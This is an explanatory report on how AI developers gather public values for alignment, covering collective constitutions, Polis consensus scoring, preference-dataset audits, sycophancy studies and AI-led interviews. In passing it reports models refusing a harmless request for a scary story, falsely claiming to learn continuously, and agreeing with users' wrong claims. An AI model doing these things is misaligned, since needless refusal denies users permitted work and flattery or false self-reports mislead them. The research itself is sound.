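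Many of the lost statements were probably duplicates or gibberish, but some expressed a clear wish. One person wrote that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", and another wanted the AI to draw on the most up-to-date database. A constitution of this kind only helps a model choose between two responses, so it can't control who uses the model or what data the model has. It also couldn't fulfil wishes about prices, jobs or whether a company should release a chatbot at all, however many people shared them. The organisers accept that reasonable people could disagree with their decisions.

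### The consensus score

Polis shows each participant a selection of statements to vote on. By comparing votes, it places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into opinion groups. In 2023 it found two. It then gives each statement a group-aware consensus score, which is the product of the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

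score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A contains 65 per cent of participants and group B the other 35 per cent. The cut-off is 0.723, as it was in 2023.

| Statement (invented) | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be polite | 95% | 92% | 94% | 0.87 | Included |
| The AI should answer without moral lectures | 90% | 30% | 69% | 0.27 | Excluded |
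| The AI should never joke about religion | 55% | 95% | 69% | 0.52 | Excluded |

All three statements would win a simple majority vote. The score excludes the rule about lectures, which most of the smaller group don't want. But it also excludes the rule about religion, although 95 per cent of the smaller group and most of the larger group agree with it.

The process requires much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85 per cent agreement in each, because 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.723. With three groups it would need about 90 per cent. A large minority therefore has something close to a veto, but it has no way to get a rule that only its members care about.

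A minority also gets this limited protection only if it appears as a separate group on the map. Suppose a tenth of each group cares passionately about some value, half of everyone else mildly agrees and the rest press "pass". Nobody objects, but only 55 per cent of each group has agreed, so the score is 0.30 and the statement fails. Every "agree" counts the same, however much the person cares. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others and that their method ignores this.

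The length of Anthropic's constitution set the cut-off. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the training would work. If the company had written a shorter constitution, the public's statements would have needed more agreement to be included.

The statements that failed for lack of general support included "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice". Two others, both supplied by the organisers as seed statements, split the opinion groups. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution therefore mentions both the common good and personal autonomy but offers no guidance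 on what to do when they conflict, as the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

### From statements to instructions

Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. Merging can remove part of what somebody said. One participant wrote that the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and should stick to facts. The organisers combined this with a similar statement into a rule about preferring facts to opinion, which left out the concern for all.

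Merging also hides how often people raised a subject. Ten statements about objectivity became four. Some participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis hadn't shown them the earlier version, so Huang and colleagues merged the duplicates. They debated whether keeping them would have represented majority opinion better, and are still not sure they made the right choice.

Next, the organisers rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that…". They changed as few words as possible, but the format can still change the meaning. One principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Whoever proposed it presumably wanted an AI that actually improves. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's principles whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously and became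 smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly said that it didn't learn from its conversations. Another public principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused a request for a very scary story about death. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of robots that threaten humans, not ghost stories. The researchers chose these prompts to expose differences between the two models, so the responses don't show how common such problems are.

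A value can pass through all these steps and still have no effect. Training applies the constitution only to responses to a fixed set of prompts. The researchers used the same prompts for both models and later called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not be relevant to any of them. Training cannot apply a principle about disability, for example, if no prompt concerns disability. The developers also had to decide how much weight to give the constitution relative to helpfulness. Their first models apologised for harmful remarks when a user had only said "hey", so they reduced the weight of the training data meant to prevent harm.

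### The two constitutions and the two models

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. By the researchers' count, about half of the concepts overlap. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) notes that the public version puts more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, and more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The public constitution has nothing closely matching Anthropic's rules against giving medical advice or saying things unsuitable for children. None of its principles mentions animals or the natural environment. Perhaps nobody proposed such a principle, or moderators removed it, or too few people agreed with it.

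The public constitution also contains several principles that are too vague to guide anyone, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "has the most good qualities". Requiring a high level of agreement favours such statements, because people who disagree about what is good can all vote for them.

The constitution made little difference to the models' measured abilities:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
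|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo points rate models by their wins in head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of the time, and the researchers describe the difference in harmlessness as only just significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, such as disability and physical appearance. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans in every ideological group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which a public that values impartiality may well have wanted.

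These tests compare the models as a whole, so they can't show whether any single value influenced the public model's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution.

### "If you think a good rule is missing"

The organisers' main reply to the charge of omission is that participants weren't limited to a list. The instructions told them that they could add a rule if a good one was missing, and others would vote on it. This is a strong reply for unasked values. Suppose only one person in 300 would think of a particular value. If everyone who thinks of it submits it, the chance that at least one of 1,002 participants does so is:

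1 − (1 − 1/300)¹⁰⁰² ≈ 96 per cent

Once one participant in a collective constitution exercise has written a statement, the others only have to recognise it. For example, only 2 per cent of the people who described their ideal AI in the PRISM survey mentioned privacy, but it became a principle in the public constitution even though it was not in any of the seed statements.

Accessibility is an even better example of a value that the organisers hadn't foreseen. Neither the seed statements nor Anthropic's constitution specifically covered adapting to people with disabilities. Participants raised the subject anyway in several statements, and enough people in both groups agreed for it to become a principle. Deliberative polls have produced no equally clear case.

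The reply is weaker for unpopular or embarrassing values. Participants voted under random ID numbers, so Ruth could have proposed flattery without anyone knowing. But if a fifth of each group agreed with it, the score would be 0.04. Many others might enjoy flattery and still vote against it, because they were voting on what the rules should be, not on what they like. And if Ruth didn't know she liked flattery, she wouldn't learn it from being shown an empty text box.

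The organisers can also reply that anyone can use their published data to recalculate the results with a different cut-off. They suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour and letting them discuss their proposals. Such examples might have prompted someone to ask whether "least scary" should apply to stories.

### OpenAI's rankings

In 2025, OpenAI used a different method to find out where the public disagreed with its existing Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts, each with four possible responses. They ranked the responses, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. An AI model then ranked the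 same responses by applying the Model Spec.

People agreed with the rankings of OpenAI's model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects people's preferences. The model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so the figure can't include disagreements on subjects it didn't think to cover.

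Rankings can capture a taste that nobody would propose as a rule. If Ruth always ranked the warmest response first, the data would show it even if she explained each choice by saying that the response was clearer. Whether that taste reaches the proposals depends on how researchers derive them from the rankings. OpenAI tried two methods. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements and kept the changes to the Spec that brought it closer to people's rankings. This could pick up a taste for flattery. In the second, a researcher drafted changes and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. Those explanations would offer little support for a taste that people disavow. However, the researcher noticed that participants would want an AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

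OpenAI considered only preferences that were shared across the sample. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the updates included guidelines on political content. The review considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation under permissive rules. Similarly, participants could judge erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional dependence. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the company alone made the final decision. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

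### Who writes the constitutions now

Company staff still write these documents, and the public has contributed only amendments. OpenAI drew on its existing documentation, research and experience for the first Model Spec, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards much broader public input, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* names collective alignment as one way to gather that input.

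In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent, honesty and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Omissions from the list therefore matter more, because models now have to rely on these values where they used to have specific rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so whatever the 2025 exercise contributed has probably survived the reorganisation.

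Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution that its Claude models used in 2023. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from the public exercise. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts. The best-documented contribution that the 1,002 members of the public made to Anthropic's products is therefore a single principle, which the company had overlooked.

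### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that votes on statements don't measure values at all. Two people who agree that an AI should be fun may want quite different things, and a model can't infer which from the statement. This is a fair criticism of the vaguer principles, but at least one of the paper's examples is unfair. The paper lists "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values that the 2023 exercise found, when that statement had failed for lack of support.

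Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice. Participants first pick one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviews them about how an AI should respond.

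Many people begin with a slogan. The chatbot might ask what good the slogan is meant to protect, or about a time when they acted on it. If they can't think of such a time, it might ask what somebody they admire would pay attention to. The result is a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing. Someone who begins with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping a person reach her own decision without pushing an agenda.

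The next step is to find out which values people consider wiser. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the character has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows form the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, then scores each value by the arrows that lead to it, giving more weight to arrows from high-scoring values. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D.

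A trial with 500 Americans, which took the typical participant 15 minutes, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, and their own method scored higher on every question about whether people trusted the process and felt it captured what they cared about. These ratings show that people recognised their values on the cards, but not whether the cards left anything out.

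Some evidence suggests that the graph treats minorities better than a consensus score does. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "informed autonomy", and it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part. When the researchers counted direct votes instead, it slipped slightly. The result is promising, but it concerns only one value on one topic.

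The interviews partly address the problem of unasked values. Follow-up questions can help people who know what matters to them but can't put it into words. Participants also judged values from other requests to be as applicable to their chosen request as values from that request, so a card can be useful beyond the situation that produced it. But participants could not add a fourth request, so a value that none of the three brought to mind would not appear.

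The method deliberately excludes dispositions that people disavow. Klingefjord and colleagues keep only the criteria that a person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend checks whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a good conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value. If the chatbot asked Ruth what she pays attention to in comments on her novel, she might admit that she looks for compliments. It would check whether she values this for its own sake, and if she considers it vanity, it would leave the compliments off her card. If she hasn't noticed that she looks for compliments, she won't mention them.

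The stories may also influence the result. GPT-4 writes them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A useful test would show other participants the same two values with the story reversed. People in the Swedish clipboard experiment readily defended reversed opinions, so some participants might well find both directions wise.

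## What preference datasets can and cannot record

A comparison can reveal a rater's preference about a feature only if the two responses differ on that feature. A preference dataset can record that a rater likes compliments, even if she never admits it, as long as she keeps choosing the warmer answer. But if both answers are equally warm, her choice reveals nothing about her taste for flattery, however strong it is.

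This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. Suppose part of a response's score is w × f, where f is how flattering the response is and w is how much people value flattery. Then:

r_A − r_B = w(f_A − f_B) + the difference in everything else

If f_A equals f_B in every pair, the first term is zero whatever the value of w, so the data would look the same whether people loved or hated flattery. Hiring more annotators wouldn't reveal which.

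### Prompt, responses and label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break down the process that produces each entry in a preference dataset:

P(p, r_A, r_B, y) = P(p) × P(r_A, r_B | p) × P(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, y is the label, and r_A and r_B now stand for the responses instead of their scores. A value can go unasked because of either of the first two terms. Ruth's taste for flattery won't show if no prompt gives a chatbot an occasion to flatter, or if the chatbot flatters everyone equally. A disavowed disposition enters through the third term, because it can influence an annotator's choice even if the annotator would deny having it.

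Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if the compared responses differ on it, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response people chose. They developed a three-step method to find both kinds without deciding in advance what to look for.

First, they convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features and uses about four for each pair.

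The second step is to describe the features, which are only numbers at this stage. An AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response in each fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature.

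The third step is a regression that predicts the label:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, z is how much more of the feature there is in A than in B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Without the length term, a feature such as "gives examples" could look popular only because annotators like longer answers.

The features captured about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 choices that annotators had explained in writing, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. But the method finds correlations, so a feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them.

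### What seven datasets contain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. Community Alignment comes from Meta, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. These are some of the features that predicted the labels, most of which came from an AI model in the case of Tulu 3:

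| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
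| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Talks about being an AI | −20 |

With a change of −31 points, a refusal would win only about 35 per cent of the time against a compliant answer of the same length. The datasets also conflict, as flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine datasets for training, and opposite preferences could then cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

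When the researchers read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that the model was usually right to refuse. The users had asked for sexual, toxic or otherwise harmful content, and they overwhelmingly voted for the model that supplied it. These votes don't necessarily reveal a preference the voters would disavow, since someone who asks for erotica and votes for the chatbot that writes it may be open about wanting it. LMArena's voters also write their own prompts, so the people who vote on refusals are largely those who make requests that chatbots refuse.

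### Eco-friendly advice that nobody requested

The 34-point penalty in Community Alignment is harder to interpret. Annotators may care less about the environment than they would admit, or they may just dislike advice they didn't ask for.

Movva and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because 75 per cent of the annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. This is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by country suggests that figure covers only annotators who placed themselves on a left–right scale. The share of all annotators appears to be about 48 per cent. Centrists may also have no strong feelings about the environment.

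The examples are more convincing. One user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommends renting or buying second-hand to be sustainable. A beginner asks for help building a website, and the rejected response begins with the environmental impact of web hosting. Even a committed environmentalist might find these answers annoying. Annotators also penalised responses that emphasised community ties or technological solutions by about 20 points each, and those that emphasised cultural or spiritual reflections by 25. They probably did not dislike all these things. Responses that gave practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or social one gained 36 points.

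But irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty. Its size varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that their attitude to the subject mattered too. It also varied between individuals. If the effect follows a bell curve with the average and spread that Movva and colleagues estimated, about 10 per cent of annotators favoured eco-friendly responses.

A better test would use questions with several sensible answers, only one of which is green, such as which car to buy. Until someone runs it, the data are mostly evidence of a dislike of unrequested advice. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when the user wants to know about it.

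### People's values and models' values

Zhang and colleagues created Community Alignment because they suspected the responses in existing datasets were too similar. To check, they compared people's preferences with the answers models normally give.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose from four responses to each. Three represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

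The analysis used two scales that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They also gave the same prompts to 21 AI models and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the middle response that people had seen.

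In every country, people's scores varied widely on both the secular-rational and self-expression scales. Almost all of the models' answers in English were secular-rational and favoured self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people scored as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

That figure probably exaggerates how badly the models served people, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. People chose it 35 per cent of the time in India and 61 per cent in the United States. Including these choices moves the results towards self-expression values, though many people in every country still lean towards survival values.

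### Asking for different answers

Developers usually produce the responses for a preference dataset by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each response is generated independently, so a model with a strong default response mostly repeats it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four responses began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

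On the survey's prompts, a set of four such answers included at least one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, averaged across models. If every answer has the same chance q of expressing them, then:

1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.15, so q ≈ 4 per cent

At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to each prompt for a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one. More randomness doesn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

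Zhang and colleagues reached 60 per cent much more efficiently by having a model write all four answers at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets that included survival values also rose, from 30 to 53 per cent. On procrastination, GPT-4o now suggested in one reply that the user might need a break, and in another that they try working on the task for five minutes.

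The next experiment tested whether this variation affects what a model can learn. The researchers used prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses and had GPT-4o play an annotator who always preferred one particular value. They then trained a small Llama model on the labels and measured how often its answers expressed that value more than the original model's did, with 50 per cent meaning no change:

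| Value the annotator preferred | Usual sampling, one model | Usual sampling, 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

These figures are for one common training method, but most of the other methods showed a similar pattern. The annotator readily expressed its preference when the responses allowed it, but the usual responses rarely did. Taking responses from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied responses. GPT-4o also scored the results, so its mistakes could affect the exact percentages, but it used the same criteria for all three sets.

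### Community Alignment and PRISM

The finished dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | 21 models, sampled independently | One model, asked for diverse values |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Comparisons by a typical annotator | 19 | 67 |
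| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

Each prompt in PRISM has a single annotator, so the data can't separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. Community Alignment makes this separation possible, at least for the 2,582 prompts that more than one person annotated.

PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to talk to the model about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, but Movva and colleagues found that the datasets measure different things. PRISM's responses to questions about abortion or religion differ mainly in whether the model engages and in what tone, while Community Alignment's responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A PRISM participant with firm views on abortion may therefore have had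 to choose between an answer and a refusal, and the label would record only that the participant wanted an answer.

Community Alignment also has gaps. Meta's researchers told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but fewer than ten people annotated each of those, too few to study disagreement. All the annotators needed some English, even those who worked in Hindi or Portuguese.

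The request for diverse values may also have caused the strange eco-friendly answers. A model that must express different values when asked about party clothes will give some answers that no sensible person wanted. This makes a preference about sustainability measurable but hard to interpret, because the value appears where it doesn't belong.

### Flattery in words and in choices

Flattery is the best-studied case of a preference that people seem to show in their choices but deny when asked. In PRISM's written answers, truthfulness was the most common request and hardly anyone asked for validation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose AI took their side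 rated its responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

No participant had to choose between the two AIs, and the people who asked for truthfulness in PRISM were a different group. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the same person says they don't want flattery but rewards it. Participants may also have mistaken agreement for good advice, in which case they were unaware of their preference for agreement rather than hiding it.

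If annotators behave in the same way, their labels should favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, in which matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. But agreeing with somebody who is right isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI model judge both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column here is calculated from the others:

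| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable response wins, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In Community Alignment, both responses were equally agreeable in 70 per cent of pairs, so choices between them couldn't reveal a preference about agreement. In the remaining pairs, annotators were almost evenly divided between the more agreeable response and the less agreeable one.

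Much of the preference for agreement in the other two datasets was reasonable. The gap between the "more" and "less" columns was about 14 points for correct factual claims. But for wrong moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's bad excuse for how they treated a friend, the gap was 23 points on LMArena, compared with 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Meta's researchers produced both this study and Community Alignment, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the overall pattern held with two other AI graders.

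Even a small bias could matter after training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis which found, roughly, that if answers endorsing a user's beliefs earn higher rewards on average, training makes the model endorse them more. But preference data doesn't seem to be the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4 points.

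AI models that supply labels can add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. Its instructions required a supportive response to "validate their views", although nobody had asked it to reward agreement. The researchers selected 20 values because they were likely to have this effect. Models trained to express them agreed inappropriately 40 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for models trained to suppress them.

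### Four repairs

Deliberately varying the responses is the most direct remedy when a dataset's comparisons leave out a value, but it is limited to the kinds of variety that the model generates. Nearly half of these varied sets still contained no response expressing survival values. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence that the usual method fails is stronger than their evidence that their own method works for values beyond the two scales.

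Developers can also audit the responses before they pay for labels. The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method require no human choices, so a developer could discover that the responses never differ in flattery and write new ones that do. But the audit lists only differences that exist, so somebody still has to notice which ones are missing.

Developers can relabel expressed preferences that they consider harmful. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals and reversed up to 1,000 labels, so that the refusal became the winner. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested whether each could pick the safe response out of several. The original model did so 8.9 per cent of the time, while guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Relabelling raised accuracy to 46.2 per cent without hurting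 performance on other tests, although the model still failed more than half of the safety tests.

The fourth option is to learn separate weights for each person. Annotators in Community Alignment disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations per annotator to learn a personal weight for this feature alone, which improved predictions of that annotator's choices by up to 1.1 per cent. The gain is small, but the method lets developers personalise a harmless feature without also personalising politics or flattery.

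Less selective personalisation can make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Movva and colleagues describe the LMArena votes against refusals as misaligned, and many people would agree after reading the examples, but the voters had no say in that judgement. The researchers treated the choice between paragraphs and bullet points as a matter of taste, and the penalty for eco-friendly advice as a signal that a model might misread. These judgements are sensible, but they came from the researchers, not the data. LMArena also ranks chatbots by users' votes, and reversing the same 1,000 labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points,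 so deciding which votes are misaligned affects companies as well as users.

The technique would work equally well on other features. A company could reverse labels to make its chatbot less flattering or more favourable to its own products. Whether or not developers should remove a preference that people disavow, they can at least publish the original labels alongside their changes. Community Alignment told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so if a developer later reverses some of their choices, anyone who uses the data needs to know which ones.

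## Methods for finding the missing questions

After an audit of a preference dataset, somebody still has to suggest what is missing. Language models have made this easier, because researchers can use them to ask follow-up questions, read huge numbers of conversations, write new dilemmas and simulate respondents.

### Letting the last answer shape the next question

A questionnaire about privacy and accuracy won't include a question about Ruth's novel, but an interviewer who heard her mention it could ask what she hopes people will tell her about it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could do this kind of interviewing. They gave it a topic and the conversation so far, and told it to write the next question. In one version it asked open questions, in another it asked yes-or-no questions,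 and in a third it made up cases for the person to judge. After five minutes, the person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from the transcript.

Each of the 388 participants considered one of three subjects: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, some wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven if speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference on the bread question could have been chance. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person had probably not thought of university addresses until they saw one.

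Some adaptive surveys only choose from a fixed set of questions. At each step, the system in *VISTA* (2026) picks the question whose answer should reveal most about a person's other preferences, and it stops when the remaining questions would add little. This saves people time but can't identify values that the questions don't cover.

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of what follow-up questions add in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. They randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. Some people explained their views by answering one fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" Others talked to an AI interviewer told to ask at most three follow-ups. The interviewer more than doubled the number of words people wrote and raised the number of reasons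 they gave by 0.75 for immigration and 0.63 for tariffs. Some of that gain may come from asking more questions, whatever the questions are, so a form that asked "Anything else?" three times would have been a fairer comparison.

The interviews also changed some opinions. When asked the same question again at the end of the survey, people who had explained their answer to the AI changed it more often than people who had explained nothing, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. On average they moved towards the extremes, though by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues had looked for a similar influence on people's judgements and found none. Still, if Ruth has no settled view about praise, a chatbot that asks her to defend one may help create it.

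The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries talked to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer. It asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups. When it asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, many people began with productivity. When it then asked what that would make possible, some talked about their families. One office worker in Colombia valued having been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. In the final count, 19 per cent mainly wanted to do better work, and 11 per cent mainly wanted time for relationships and leisure.

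Anthropic had no comparison group without follow-ups, so we can't tell how many of that 11 per cent would have mentioned their families anyway. The follow-up also implies that something deeper lies behind the first answer, which may push people towards a more admirable wish, such as cooking with their mother rather than having a shorter inbox. The same pressure could lead Ruth away from flattery. About 11 per cent of the respondents volunteered a worry that AI is too agreeable, but an interview like this can show what people think of flattery without showing whether they reward it.

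The choice of model also matters, because an interviewer has to decide which answers to follow up, and models often disagree about this. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 models 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing in relation to each of 71 topics. Most correlations between pairs of models fell between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to reach a majority. All 11 models gave it a high score on the topic of multi-party systems, but on the topic of opposing collectivism, one Llama model scored it at 1.00 and three Qwen models scored it at roughly zero. The experiment involved no real respondents, so the effect of these differences on actual interviews is unknown, but running the same interview plan on several models would be an inexpensive precaution.

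### Whether people tell a machine more

Ruth might find it easier to confess to a chatbot because it has no face to show disapproval. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants said some things would be easier to disclose to a chatbot, 6 preferred a human and 44 saw no great difference. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel watched or judged. But some participants also gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to satisfy.

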